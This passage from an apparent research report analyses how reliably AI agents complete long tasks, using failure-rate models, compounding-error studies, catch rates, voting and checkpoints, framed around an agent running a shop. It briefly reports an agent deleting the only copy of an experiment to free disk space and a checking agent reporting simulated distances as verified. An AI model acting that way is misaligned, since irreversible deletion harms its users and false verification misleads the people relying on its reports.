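Banking tasks produced even more mixed results. In *Bank-World* (2026), a Gemini model attempted 25 tasks eight times each. It failed every attempt on six tasks and succeeded on only some attempts on the other 19. An Opus model failed every attempt on eight tasks, had mixed results on 11 and succeeded every time on six. Princeton's *Key Findings*, a summary of research on agent reliability, similarly concludes that agents that can solve a task often fail to do so consistently. "Always or never" therefore describes much of METR's suite fairly well, but not some banking tasks.

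Running each task only a few times exaggerates how often all its runs have the same result. *Contain, Conform, Compare (Extended Version)* (2026), a study of small coding agents, found that the baseline agent failed all eight runs on 83 of 128 tasks. According to the paper, an agent that solves a task one time in ten would still fail all eight runs 43% of the time.

The same arithmetic applies to success. With METR's six runs per task, an agent that completes a task 90% of the time will succeed in all six runs about half the time. Six successes show with 95% confidence only that the chance of success is above 61%. An owner who wants 99% reliability can't confirm it from a list of tasks that an agent solved in all six runs.

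### Length as a measure of difficulty

Another explanation of METR's curve does not use a failure rate. Jacob Hilton's *Task duration as a Bradley–Terry score* proposes that longer tasks are harder because they are more likely to contain one very hard part. The Bradley–Terry method rates players so that the odds of one beating another equal the ratio of their scores.

Hilton's model works like a contest between the agent and the task. The task draws a number of random difficulties in proportion to its length, the agent draws a number of random values in proportion to its ability, and the agent succeeds if its highest value beats the task's highest. With n draws for the agent and m for the task, each of the n + m draws is equally likely to be the highest, so the chance of success is n/(n + m). If m is proportional to human time, this becomes

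S(t) = 1 / (1 + t/T₅₀),

which is METR's log-logistic curve with a slope of exactly 1. The formula has only one adjustable number, so it is as simple as the exponential.

Hilton checked the prediction against METR's fits. The slopes for 14 AI models ranged from 0.71 to 1.13, with Claude 3.7 Sonnet at 1.01. Most were somewhat below 1. Hilton expected values slightly below 1 because errors in the human times flatten the curve. The human slope was only 0.56, which the theoretical model doesn't explain.

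The exponential and Hilton's curve give the same chance of success at the horizon but different chances far beyond it. For the 40-hour agent, Hilton's curve gives a 20% chance of getting through the manager's 160-hour month, against 6% on the exponential, and an 8% chance of getting through three months, against 0.02%. In Hilton's model, an extra hour can cause a failure only if it brings something harder than anything before it, and this becomes less likely as the work goes on.

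Hilton argues that a constant failure rate leaves out an agent's ability to recover from small errors, and that the contest leaves out failures on parts of a task that are easier than the hardest one. The skipped steps in the cockpit tests are failures on easier parts. Ord replied that it would be more natural for the agent to face the subtasks one after another, each with its own chance of success. His constant rate and a task decided by its hardest part would then be the two extreme cases. He called the constant rate a first approximation and expected better models to beat it.

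For a shop, Hilton's account makes the events an agent must handle matter more than the hours it runs. The hardest part of the year might be a tax return, a dispute with the landlord or the Christmas stock order. Eleven quiet months would then be weak evidence that the agent could handle the twelfth, and an owner would learn more by testing it on last year's tax return than by watching it answer emails for another month.

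### What one shop's record shows

The curves across tasks are still the right guide for an owner who doesn't know how hard a particular shop is for the agent. They average over easy and hard cases, so they give the chance of success for a shop picked at random, provided METR's tasks resemble the shop's work. Differences between shops matter once the owner has seen the agent work in that shop.

Suppose shops vary like the tasks in the mixture, so that half are hard, with a half-life of 10 hours, and half are easy, with a half-life of 1,000 hours. Before the agent starts, its chance of getting through a 160-hour month is 45%. After 20 hours without a fatal failure, the chance that the shop is easy rises from 50% to 80%, and after 40 hours to 94%. If the agent gets through the whole month, the shop is almost certainly easy, and the chance of getting through the next month is 90%.

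The clean month has shown that the agent can run this shop. Unless a second shop has a lot in common with the first, the chance of a clean first month there is still about 45%. For the same reason, a trial of ten copies of the agent in ten different shops measures how the agent does on average, and may be a poor guide to how it will do in the owner's own shop.

Restarting the agent after an early failure helps very little in this example. If the agent fails within the first 20 hours, there is a 98% chance that the shop is hard, and a fresh copy has less than a 2% chance of getting through a full month. But a failure after 300 hours is probably bad luck, because an agent almost never lasts that long in a hard shop. A fresh copy would again have a 90% chance of getting through the month.

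The banking and cockpit results show that real agents are less clear-cut than this example, so an early failure should lower the owner's confidence less than it does here. How quickly a record becomes convincing depends on how much shops vary in difficulty for an agent, which nobody has measured.

An owner could get some of the missing evidence by giving several copies of the agent the same month of past records and comparing their decisions. If all the copies make the same ruinous stock order, another copy would probably make it too, and the owner should change the instructions or try a different AI model. If only one does, the failure was partly chance, and a restart or a second opinion could prevent it.

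A rising failure rate would be a reason to restart an agent before it fails. If an agent running a shop has a 50% chance of lasting 40 hours and k is 2, its chance of lasting 160 hours in a single run is 1 in 65,536. If a fresh copy took over every ten hours, with none of the previous copy's accumulated mistakes, the chance of getting through the 160 hours would be 50%.

A fresh copy would still inherit the shop's debts, contracts and unhappy customers, so scheduled restarts can remove only the risk that builds up in the agent's own notes and working memory. Each new copy also has to learn the shop again. If k is above 1 only because METR's longer tasks are more intricate, restarts would add this relearning and bring no benefit.

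## Measuring whether errors compound from step to step

METR's data record whether a run succeeded but not when it went wrong, so Zhao could only infer how the failure rate changes within a task. Experiments that control the number of steps can measure the change more directly. Most of those published in 2025 and 2026 use simple artificial tasks. On some chains of steps, the success rate falls much faster as steps are added than it would if errors were independent, and on others it falls much more slowly.

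### What independent errors predict

The baseline uses the same assumption as the half-life, that steps are independent. If an agent gets each step right with probability r, its chance of getting through n steps without a mistake is r^n. At r = 99%, that chance is 37% for 100 steps.

The success rate falls below r^n if steps become less reliable as the run goes on, and stays above it if the agent repairs its mistakes or improves with practice.

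People who say that errors compound often mean only r^n. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, made this argument in a March 2023 talk with a slide headed "Autoregressive LLMs are Doomed". An autoregressive model writes one token, or word fragment, at a time, and each token becomes part of the input for the next. If every token has a small chance of making the answer wrong, the chance of a correct answer falls exponentially as the answer gets longer. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) notes that this kind of argument assumes, as the half-life does, that errors are independent and never repaired.

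One objection to using a single error rate is that most tokens carry almost no risk. *The Architecture of Errors* (2026) uses two rates instead, one for a small number of key tokens and one for the rest. If each of 1,000 tokens has a 0.1% chance of ruining the answer, 37% of answers are correct. If only 50 of those tokens carry that risk, 95% are correct. Similarly, a few large orders and contracts carry most of the risk in running a shop.

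Sinha and colleagues add that, by the same arithmetic, a small improvement in the per-step success rate r makes a model's 50% horizon much longer. Raising r from 99% to 99.9% lengthens it from 69 steps to 693.

### Chains on which success collapses

The clearest evidence against independent errors comes from repetitive tasks. *A Quantitative Study of Sustained Focus in Large Language Models* (Hou, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) tested five leading models of the time on repeating one operation many times within a single answer, without tools. The models shifted every letter of a string to the next letter of the alphabet, added long numbers, or multiplied strings of symbols from quantum mechanics. Most lengths had about 100 problems, and an answer counted only if it was entirely correct.

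The r^n curve failed on all 19 combinations of model and task. Accuracy stayed nearly perfect on short strings and then collapsed, with the halfway point anywhere from 7 to 344 positions. Hou and colleagues describe the collapse with the formula

S(N) = exp(−β N α^(N−1)),

where N is the length of the string, β is the error rate on a single step and α is the factor by which that rate grows with each extra position. At α = 1, errors are independent. The fitted values were between 1.003 and 1.10, which sounds harmless. But with β = 0.001 and α = 1.02, the model gets 88% of 50-letter strings right, 49% of 100-letter strings and 6% of 150-letter strings. Independence would predict 77% at 100 letters from the result at 50. Three other formulas with a plateau and a collapse fit about as well, so the data establish the collapse but not this particular formula.

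A mixture of easy and hard problems can't explain the result, because mixing only flattens a success curve.

Mistakes that cause further mistakes don't lower the chance of a perfect answer, although people often assume they do. An answer that is perfect up to the 50th letter contains no mistake that could mislead the model at the 51st. The chance of a perfect answer therefore depends only on how likely the model is to make a first mistake. For a given average error rate, more runs are perfect when errors come in bunches. An agent that averages one error per 100 steps completes 37% of 100-step runs perfectly if the errors are independent. If they come in bunches of five, there is one bunch per 500 steps on average, and about 82% of the runs are perfect.

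Hou and colleagues found that long strings are harder per letter than short ones. They also split the multiplication problems into parts, which the model solved separately and then joined. If errors were independent, splitting would make no difference. For Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, the length at which half the answers were right rose from about 80 positions to 136 with two parts and 155 with three. The smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash often made mistakes when joining the parts, which cancelled much of the gain.

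*Staying on Task* (2026) reports a similar loss on tasks that require a model to process every record in a long input. The best model tested, from DeepSeek, scored 0.909 on inputs of 4,000 tokens and 0.554 on inputs of 128,000. The score gives credit for partly correct answers, so it should hardly change with length if records were equally easy at every length. At 128,000 tokens, the model completed only 41 of 240 tasks without a mistake. It scored 0.961 on arithmetic but 0.262 on rearranging tables, so the type of work mattered as much as the length.

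When agents act step by step, their success rate can decline steadily as errors compound or collapse suddenly. Mittal (2026), in *How Fast Do Agents Rot?*, tested nine models on four artificial tasks: keeping account balances, tracking a variable, editing a string, and following a hidden chain of links with one tool call per link. The 10,664 runs ranged from two to 32 steps. In 28 of the 36 combinations of model and task, r^n (a constant success rate r at each of n steps) fitted the results better than a straight line or a sudden threshold. In the other eight, strong models stayed nearly perfect up to a critical length and then collapsed.

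The hidden chain produced the steepest losses. Seven of the nine models always succeeded at two steps, but none succeeded more than a third of the time at 16. Qwen2.5-72B, an open model from Alibaba, succeeded every time at two and four steps, 87% of the time at eight and 13% at 16. If failures were independent from step to step, its eight-step result would imply 76% success at 16. The percentages are consistent with only 15 runs per length, but the gap between 76% and 13% is far too large to be chance. All nine models were much weaker than the best models of late 2026, whose success rates on chains this simple would probably collapse only at greater lengths, if at all.

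Mittal also projects success at longer lengths, but those figures are worth checking before use. Mittal gives a 42% chance of completing eight steps with the average r of 0.61, but 0.61^8 is 2%. The larger figure could come from averaging separate predictions for each model and task, some with r close to 1, though Mittal doesn't describe doing so.

Agents also did worse on longer chains of steps in more realistic work. *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?* (Wang, Bai and colleagues, 2026) introduces a benchmark called HORIZON, which lengthens tasks by inserting necessary steps or joining several tasks into one. It reports on more than 3,100 runs by versions of GPT-5 and Claude 4 on websites, operating systems, databases and simulated robots. Success rates held steady or declined gently on the shorter versions, then dropped sharply, whereas an r^n curve falls fastest at the start. The drop came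 after fewer steps on websites than on databases and operating systems, so no single number of steps marks the point at which agents break down.

### Chains that hold up better than expected

The main contrary result comes from *APIFlow-Bench* (2026), which uses newer models and tests agents on chains of up to 20 dependent subtasks that involve calling software services. It also tests each subtask alone to predict how often agents would complete a chain if failures were independent, given the difficulty of each subtask. For chains of two subtasks, the predicted and actual completion rates are both about 84%. For chains of 20, the predicted rate is 41.4%, but agents completed 74.4%. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 completed 94.9% of the subtasks when tested on each alone, which would give about 35% over 20, but it completed 72.7% of the full chains.

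Part of the gap comes from the grading. A chain passes if the last subtask and the earlier results it depends on are correct, so an agent can make harmless mistakes that would have counted as failures if each subtask were graded separately. The rest of the gap may be real competence. For a shop owner, this grading is closer to what matters than Hou and colleagues' all-or-nothing rule, because a shop also survives mistakes that nothing later depends on.

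Strict grading and outcome grading can therefore lead to opposite conclusions about whether the same agent's errors compound. A claim that success falls "faster than independent errors" is hard to interpret without the grading rule.

### When the longer tasks are different tasks

Khanal, Tao and Zhou (2026) conclude in *Beyond pass@1* that success falls faster than r^n. They ran ten open models on 396 tasks in software, web research and document processing, three times per task with each of two agent designs, for 23,392 runs. With the simpler design, average success was 76% on tasks that take a person up to five minutes, 60% on tasks of five to 30 minutes, 51% on tasks of 30 minutes to two hours, and 52% on longer tasks.

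The main example is Qwen3 30B, which completed 75.8% of the short tasks and 22.2% of the 30-to-120-minute ones. If steps failed independently and the longer tasks had four times as many steps, the model would have completed 0.758⁴, or 33%, of them. If they had six times as many, the smallest ratio consistent with the human completion times, the prediction would be 19%, and the model did slightly better than that.

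Qwen3 30B is an exception even with the factor of four. Under the same calculation, eight of the ten models are above the prediction. The table shows four of the ten models.

| Model | Short tasks | 30-to-120-minute tasks, predicted | 30-to-120-minute tasks, observed |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3 | 92.9% | 74.5% | 84.8% |
| GLM-4.5 Air | 94.9% | 81.1% | 78.8% |
| Mistral 24B | 73.7% | 29.5% | 62.6% |
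| Qwen3 30B | 75.8% | 33.0% | 22.2% |

Adding work to a task can't make it easier to finish, so the levelling at the end of the curve must come from comparing different kinds of task. Document tasks that take a person 45 to 60 minutes needed only four to eight tool calls, compared with 15 to 25 for software tasks of the same length. With partial credit, software scores fell from 0.90 on the shortest tasks to 0.44 on the longest, while document-processing scores fell only from 0.74 to 0.71.

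Khanal and colleagues also found that more runs ended before the first subtask was complete when tasks were longer. For GLM-4.5 Air, the share rose from 1% to 25%. They read this as a sign that errors lead to more errors. But an agent that fails on the first subtask has had little time to build on its mistakes, so a more likely explanation is that the longer tasks were harder from the start.

### Whether one mistake leads to another

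An experimenter can test whether early mistakes cause later ones by planting mistakes. Sinha and colleagues gave models a dictionary of common words, each with a number. At every turn, the model received one word, looked up its number and added it to a running total. The task required no planning or outside knowledge. All but the two smallest models almost always got the first turn right, but even the best of those tested, Qwen3 32B, had less than a 50% chance of completing 15 turns without a mistake.

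The researchers then replaced the models' earlier answers with artificial ones and varied how many were wrong. They counted a turn as correct if the model added the right number to the previous total, even if that total was wrong, so an inherited error didn't count twice. Models of more than 200 billion parameters were still nearly perfect at turn 100 when the history had no errors, but their accuracy at that turn fell steadily as the number of wrong answers in the history rose. Sinha and colleagues call this self-conditioning, meaning that a model trained to continue a text in the most likely way will tend to continue a text full of mistakes with more mistakes.

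Models that reason before answering did not have this weakness. The reasoning versions of Qwen3 were just as accurate at turn 100 when every earlier answer was wrong. Their written reasoning did not refer back to those answers, which may be why. Today's agents generally run on reasoning models, so self-conditioning in its simplest form is probably less of a danger to them than to the models that first showed it.

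More realistic tasks show signs of the same problem. Sinha and colleagues read other researchers' notes on failed runs and judged that about 20% of the failures on a general-assistant benchmark, 33% on a shopping website and 48% on simulated household chores resembled self-conditioning. They warn that such judgements are subjective. One of Wang and colleagues' seven types of failure, "history error accumulation", is similar. In one example, an agent builds a database table that wrongly includes deleted records, and every later analysis reuses it. An agent running a shop could likewise reuse a wrong stock count in later decisions. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026), a review of this research, rates the evidence that errors make later errors more likely as moderate.

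Mittal concludes that the failure rate rises during long runs, because accuracy per step dropped from 58% in the first third to 44% in the last third. A simpler explanation is that agents rarely recover after a first mistake, which Mittal also found. If so, the share of runs already off course grows over time, and average accuracy falls even if the chance of a first mistake never changes. That would also fit the r^n curves in 28 of the 36 combinations.

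To see how the chance of a first failure changes, researchers have to record when each run fails. Bogdanov, Manakina and Lung (2026) did this in *Evaluation of Multi-Turn Consistency in LLM Agents* for 84,540 runs of a game based on the marshmallow test. At each of 20 steps, the agent could take one marshmallow and end the game or keep waiting for two. They estimated survival curves with the Kaplan–Meier method, which treats runs that never fail as having lasted at least until the end of the game.

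About 6.2% of the agents gave in at the first step, and 17.6% had done so by the end. After the first step, the risk averaged only 0.7% per step. The failure rate therefore fell, but these figures pool eight models and 64 versions of the instructions, some far riskier than others. Telling the agent to play a child rather than an adult, for instance, raised the odds of giving in at any step more than eightfold. The most impulsive combinations of model and instructions dropped out first, as hard tasks do in a mixture, which lowered the average risk among the agents that remained. Among individual models, the risk was nearly flat for GPT-4o mini and Claude 3 Haiku, high at the start for Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, and had an early and a late peak for Llama 3.1 8B.

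The game ends when an agent gives in, so no agent has to work with the results of its own mistakes. The experiment measures persistence over 20 nearly identical choices and has little to do with how a shop goes wrong, but its method of recording the time of each failure would work well for a shop.

### How to test an agent for compounding

An owner or evaluator can separate these explanations by combining four things that the experiments mostly did one at a time.

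The first, which Zhao also recommends, is to use the same task at several lengths, with each longer version beginning exactly like the shorter one. For a shop, the versions could be the first 10, 20 and 40 human-hours of the same past month. Only the length changes, which avoids the problem that undermines the comparison between short and long tasks in *Beyond pass@1*.

Each version then needs repeated runs. If the failure rate is constant, an agent that succeeds in half of its 40-hour runs should succeed in 71% of its 20-hour runs. If the failure rate rises in proportion to the time elapsed, the agent should succeed in 84% of them. Telling these two cases apart reliably takes a little over 100 runs at each length. An evaluator who uses several shops has to compare success rates within each shop, or use pairs of runs as in Zhao's method, because pooling easy and hard shops would hide a rising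 failure rate.

During the runs, someone has to log every mistake at the step that caused it, which may be long before anyone notices. *Latent Failure, Distant Repair* (2026) examined 619 failures of agents that operate computers. The median delay between the cause and the first visible sign was 17 steps, and 60% of the failures that showed any sign showed it only at the last step. The log should also separate new mistakes from inherited ones. If an agent correctly multiplies a wrong stock count by the right price, the wrong total is an inherited mistake.

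Finally, the evaluator plants mistakes. At some point in a clean run, they make two copies of the agent's notes, its files and the state of the shop. They change one fact in one copy, such as a supplier's minimum order, and let both continue. Any difference in the number of new mistakes is an effect of the planted one. The evaluator repeats this with several kinds of mistake, because a wrong bank balance does harm that a wrong delivery date may not.

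Planting mistakes is necessary because mistakes cluster even when none causes another. Suppose an agent errs on 1% of steps in easy shops and 10% in hard ones, always independently, and the two kinds of shop are equally common. The chance of a mistake at the next step is 9.2% after a mistake and 5.3% after a correct step, only because a mistake is evidence that the shop is hard.

The table shows what each explanation predicts. More than one can be true of the same agent.

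| Measurement | Independent steps | Long runs are harder in themselves | Mistakes cause mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of a first mistake as the run goes on | Constant | Rises | Constant |
| New mistakes after a planted one, compared with the clean copy | Same | Same | More |
| Success at double the length, if any mistake is a failure | The square | Below the square | The square |
| Success at double the length, if only fatal mistakes are failures | The square | Below the square | Below the square |

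The second row directly tests for compounding in the strict sense. The last row matters most to an owner because small mistakes that raise the chance of a fatal one show up there but not in the row above it.

Steps from the same run are not independent. *Modeling Memory-Dependent Reliability of LLMs* (2026) warns that failures cluster within a session and that ignoring this makes estimates overconfident. An evaluator with 20 runs of 100 steps should therefore calculate the margin of error from the 20 runs, not from the 2,000 steps.

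### From chains of steps to months of business

The experiments cover at most a few hundred steps, and most cover fewer than 50. Running a shop that takes 480 hours of human work over three months would involve thousands of steps. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) notes that existing benchmarks last minutes and lists as an open question how an agent's memory and files drift away from the truth over hours or days.

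The exact collapse points don't apply to a real business, because they depend on the model and the type of work, and because Hou and colleagues forbade the tools that any real agent would use for sums. The difference between the two grading rules does apply, because a shop can survive many mistakes, as the chains in *APIFlow-Bench* can. A collapse on tasks that require perfection is therefore a poor guide to how soon an agent will ruin a business.

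The effect of planted mistakes probably carries over too, in a different form. The reasoning models that ignored their earlier answers could do so because they still had all the words and the dictionary. An agent in its third month can't rebuild the shop's position from the beginning. It has to rely on its notes, its price list and the contracts it has signed, any of which may contain an old mistake. According to *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (2026), the main difficulty of long runs is that agents can't see their own errors and so can't recover from them.

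Evidence is mixed on whether notes help an agent. Khanal and colleagues gave their agents a notepad whose contents the model saw at every turn. On the two longer groups of tasks, it made six of the ten models worse and none better. Mittal found that success fell faster when the agent saw only a shortened history and a summary of the current state. A shorter history helped in Sinha and colleagues' adding game, where a model needs only the latest total. An agent running a shop needs some of its history and can be misled by other parts, and no experiment has yet shown which notes it should keep for months.

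A short trial would miss a slow build-up of mistakes, just as it would miss a small weekly loss of cash. Suppose an agent starts with a failure rate that gives it a 90% chance of getting through a 160-hour month, but outdated notes and bad contracts raise that rate every week by a tenth of its starting level. Its chance of getting through the first month is then 89%, too close to 90% for any affordable trial to detect the difference. Its chance of getting through three months is 61%, compared with 73% at a constant rate, and for 12 months it is 1.4%, compared with 28%.

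## Counting errors that are caught and repaired

An agent running a shop has longer to fix a mistake than it would in one of METR's tests, because the shop keeps trading. If it prices a $40 kettle at $4 on Monday and corrects the price on Tuesday, the shop loses a little money. A late order usually means an empty shelf for a week. An error ends the business, or forces the owner to step in, only if nobody repairs it in time.

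### The catch rate

The catch rate, c, is the share of would-be fatal errors that someone notices and repairs in time, whether that is the agent itself, another program or a person. Suppose the agent makes would-be fatal errors at a constant rate λ, and each has the same chance c of a timely repair, whatever happened to the others. Then

fatal failure rate = λ(1 − c),

and the chance of getting through t human-hours is 0.5^((1 − c)t/T₅₀). A catch rate of 90% therefore turns a half-life of 40 hours into one of 400.

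In a manager's 160-hour month, the 40-hour agent makes about 2.8 errors that would be fatal if not repaired, and in three months it makes 8.3. A 90% chance of getting through the month requires a failure rate of at most 0.00066 per human-hour, and the agent's rate before repairs is 0.0173. The share of errors missed, 1 − c, can therefore be at most 0.038, or one in 26, so the catch rate must be at least 96.2%. A 90% chance over three months (480 hours) requires a catch rate of 98.7%, and a 99% chance over one month requires 99.6%, or one missed error in 276.

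The table shows the chance of survival at different catch rates, with an agent that has a 160-hour horizon for comparison.

| Catch rate | 40-hour agent, one month | 40-hour agent, three months | 160-hour agent, one month |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 6% | 0.02% | 50% |
| 50% | 25% | 1.6% | 71% |
| 90% | 76% | 44% | 93% |
| 95% | 87% | 66% | 97% |
| 96.2% | 90% | 73% | 97% |
| 98.7% | 96% | 90% | 99% |
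| 99.6% | 99% | 97% | 99.7% |

A small drop in the catch rate can cancel a large improvement in the agent. With a 98% catch rate, the 40-hour agent has a 95% chance of getting through the month. If the owner switches to the 160-hour agent but the catch rate falls to 92%, the chance is still 95%. That upgrade represents about seven months of progress at a doubling time of 3.6 months. The catch rate could plausibly fall like this because a better agent makes fewer obvious mistakes, so the remaining ones are harder to spot, and an owner who rarely finds anything wrong may stop looking closely.

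The 40-hour horizon already includes some repairs. METR's agents can correct their own errors before a run ends, and only the errors that remain count as failures. Reducing the failure rate by the share of errors that agents usually fix themselves would therefore count those repairs twice. The catch rate in the formula covers only additional repairs, such as when a customer complains about a price and the agent corrects it. But if a shop gives the agent less feedback than METR's tasks do, the agent will repair fewer of its own errors, and λ will be higher than the value calculated from the horizon.

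When an owner combines checks, the catch rate to use in the formula depends on whether the checks miss the same errors. Two checks that each catch 80% of errors catch 96% together if their misses are independent, which gives the 40-hour agent a 90% chance of getting through the month. If the second check misses the same errors as the first, the catch rate stays at 80% and the chance is 57%.

### The shop as a repairable system

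So far, the calculations ask how long the agent lasts before its first fatal failure. Engineers use other measures for machines that they repair and restart. The mean time between failures is how long the machine runs on average before it breaks, and the mean time to repair is how long it then stays broken. The share of time in working order, or availability, is

mean time between failures / (mean time between failures + mean time to repair).

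The 40-hour agent fails on average once per 58 human-hours of work, or about every ten days in a shop with 40 human-hours of work a week. If noticing and fixing each failure takes a day, the shop is in working order 91% of the time. That rises to 99% if it takes two hours and falls to 59% if it takes a week. Only the ratio of this repair time to the time between failures matters, so halving the repair time helps as much as doubling the time between failures. An owner may find it cheaper to detect failures sooner than to buy a better agent.

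Availability suits a business when failures do damage in proportion to how long they last and someone can repair them, as in an online shop whose owner checks in every evening. Time to first failure is the better measure when a single error can be ruinous, as with a bad lease, or when nobody can step in. Many shops need availability for wrong prices and late orders, and a survival probability for contracts and taxes.

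Repair time also affects the catch rate, because an error left long enough can become irreparable. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* illustrates this with a model, using invented numbers, in which an agent's run is clean, contaminated or irreversibly failed. At each step, a clean run has a 3% chance of becoming contaminated, and a contaminated run has a 5% chance of failing irreversibly. Without repair, about 10% of runs survive 100 steps. If a contaminated run also has a 25% chance of repair at each step, about 60% survive. Repair is then five times as likely as irreversible failure at each step, so it comes first five times out of six, a catch rate of 83%.

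For the 40-hour agent to reach 96.2%, repair has to happen about 25 times as fast as errors become irreparable. If a shop's errors become irreparable after 30 days on average, someone has to repair them within about 1.2 days on average. For the three-month target of 98.7%, the average repair time has to be within about nine hours.

An owner could also use logs to account for repairs instead of guessing a catch rate. *Measuring the Unmeasurable* (2026) models a run as a series of moves between states, such as planning, calling a tool and retrying, until it ends in success or fatal failure. An owner can estimate the probability of each move by counting moves in past logs, then calculate the chance of success within any number of steps. Because the model includes retries, repairs don't need a separate formula. On seven sets of artificial logs, the predicted success curve stayed within 5.3 percentage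 points of the curve in logs held back for testing. The method has not yet been tested this way on logs of real agents.

A shop would also need a different version of the model, because a business has no successful end state. If the agent keeps returning to a state where it has any chance of failing fatally, it will eventually fail, so the useful question is how long that takes. The model assumes that the next move depends only on the current state, so a fifth retry is as likely to succeed as the first. The paper includes a test of whether the logs contradict this assumption.

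### How often agents repair their own errors

METR's 2025 transcripts showed agents getting better at changing course after a failed action, and later studies have counted repairs directly. *When to Intervene?* (Duan, Jia and colleagues, 2026) examined 1,403 errors in 1,259 runs by agents that used websites and office software. The agents repaired 725 of the errors (52%) without outside help, often within a few steps. They repaired 55% on desktop tasks and 33% on web tasks, but the web tasks used a different model and agent design. Two AI models labelled the errors, and three researchers checked every label.

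*Selecting Long-Horizon Trajectories for Reliable and Efficient Terminal-Agent Training*, a 2026 study of agents that work through a command line, reports that the agent made an error and then fixed it in 39% to 44% of successful runs on 36 tasks. This range leaves out runs in which the repair failed, so it doesn't give the success rate of repairs.

Whether an agent recovers from an error depends largely on whether something signals it. *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* covers 2,518 runs in which people marked the first mistake, if there was one. Agents still solved the task in 30.5% of the runs that contained a mistake. On software tasks, agents overlooked the mistake in their reasoning in 76% of cases, yet they solved the task 72% of the time because failing tests and error messages exposed the problem. On computer-use tasks, they usually noticed the mistake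 but solved only 19% of the tasks because they had less feedback. When there was no visible sign of trouble, agents caught their first mistake in about one run in seven.

Experiments that plant errors give similar results. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* describes one where researchers made an agent's tools misbehave. Agents flagged an explicit error message in 91% of trials but a plausible wrong value in only 59%. Even if agents repaired every error they flagged, both rates would fall short of the 96.2% that the 40-hour agent needs for a month. *How Do Hardware Faults Manifest Differently in LLM Agents?* (2026) simulated computer faults that garbled a model's output. Agents still completed the task after 3.3% to 25.9% of malformed tool calls, either because they saw that nothing had changed or because they compared their call with the tool's required format.

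Repairs can also be slow. In the simulated survival world of *ASIWorld* (2026), most agents eventually recovered from explicit errors, but one model had 468 building requests rejected for an invalid site before seven succeeded. Agents struggled more with jobs that had many stages and gave no error message when one was missing. For computer-use agents, *Lost in Recovery* (2026) concludes that current models lack both the tendency and the ability to recover on their own, and that bringing in a model that is good at recovery closes much of the gap.

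When a payment is declined or an order form is rejected, an agent running a shop gets an explicit error and will probably deal with it. A price that is 10% too low produces no error message, and the only sign is faster sales. An owner can raise the catch rate by adding checks that produce explicit errors where there were none, such as a program that blocks any price below cost or any order above a set share of the bank balance.

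*Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* used an AI model to annotate 95 failed runs. In 68 of them, something in the record contradicted the error before the run failed, but in 60 of those 68 no agent acted on it. In one example, a checking agent noted that distances to some gyms were "simulated" and still reported the gyms as verified. Agents or their tools flagged a problem in 29 runs, but no response removed the underlying error. Typically, the agent changed its next action but kept the false belief behind the problem. Since the sample contains only failures, it can't show how often agents succeed in repairing errors.

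### Splitting work into steps and voting

In November 2025, Elliot Meyerson and colleagues reported that language models had completed a task of a million steps without an error. They split the work into tiny steps, checked each one for errors and chose answers by a vote among several attempts.

The arithmetic of voting explains how this is possible. Suppose copies of a model answer the same step until one answer is k votes ahead. If each copy is right with probability p, independently of the others, and the wrong copies all give the same wrong answer, the wrong answer wins with probability

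1 / (1 + (p/(1 − p))^k).

At p = 99%, a single copy has practically no chance of getting through a million steps. Requiring a lead of three votes raises the chance to 36%. Requiring a lead of four raises it to 99% and takes about four model calls per step. Each vote added to the required lead multiplies the risk per step by about 1/99 and adds about one call per step.

For the 40-hour agent, a manager's month is 640 steps of 15 minutes, each with a 0.43% chance of failure. Requiring a two-vote lead at each step would raise the agent's chance of getting through the month from 6% to 99% and take roughly twice as much computation.

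However, this result depends on the copies making different mistakes. If one in ten of the agent's errors is shared by every copy, voting can't catch those errors, and the chance falls to 75%. If half are shared, it falls to 25%. Shared errors may well be common, since one model's repeated runs of a METR task usually all succeed or all fail. Copies may disagree more often on single steps than on whole tasks, but an owner shouldn't assume that they do.

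Voting also needs small steps whose answers can be compared. Copies can vote on how many kettles to order, given the stock count and last month's sales, but not easily on a letter to the landlord. If the stock count is wrong, the copies may all agree on the wrong order.

### Checkpoints and restarts

A checkpoint is a saved copy of the agent's notes and files that it can return to after an error. Saving copies takes few resources, but returning to one helps only if the error arose after the copy was made and was caused by something a second attempt might change. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* estimates that restoring the agent's own state would have been enough in 35 of the 95 failed runs. In 56, the fault lay in the plan, the instructions or the rule for when to stop, so the agent would have repeated it. These figures are judgements from reading the records, not results from testing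 checkpoints.

Restoring the agent's files doesn't undo what it did outside them. An agent that returns to Monday's notes may pay Monday's invoice again. The same paper cites a benchmark in which agents that retried after losing a confirmation message duplicated the action in 53% of trials. In another benchmark, the share of duplicates fell from 28% to 4% when every request carried a unique reference that let the receiving system recognise repeats. A shop can easily do the same with unique order numbers.

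Other actions can't be undone. An audit in *Locating Hidden Failures* found 65 unsafe actions, 75% of them irreversible. One agent ran out of disk space and deleted the only copy of a long-running experiment, and the scorer still marked the task as solved. A checkpoint the agent couldn't delete would have saved the files. But a checkpoint can't undo a signed lease, so irreversible actions have to be checked before the agent takes them.

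### A second agent as reviewer

Review by another AI model costs less than review by a person, but general-purpose models are poor at finding mistakes in long records. *Locating Hidden Failures* tested six leading models as judges. The best found the first mistake in 26.8% of failed software runs and 32.3% of computer-use runs, and accuracy fell as runs got longer. Some judges flagged too many correct runs, and others missed too many failures.

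A small model trained on the researchers' labelled mistakes did better. It scored several attempts at each task and picked the one most likely to be correct. The table compares its picks with a single attempt.

| Benchmark | Attempts per task | Single attempt | Reviewer's pick | Share of failures removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench (command line) | 5 | 81.8% | 90.2% | 46% |
| SWE-bench (software) | 3 | 75.6% | 78.0% | 10% |
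| BixBench (biology data) | 16 | 50.1% | 53.2% | 6% |

The last column is the closest thing here to a measured catch rate, and it is far below 96%. At a catch rate of 46%, the 40-hour agent's chance of getting through the month would be 22%. The picks are also limited because a reviewer can't choose a correct attempt if all of them fail. In a shop, an owner can compare several attempts only for work that the agent drafts before acting, such as a stock order.

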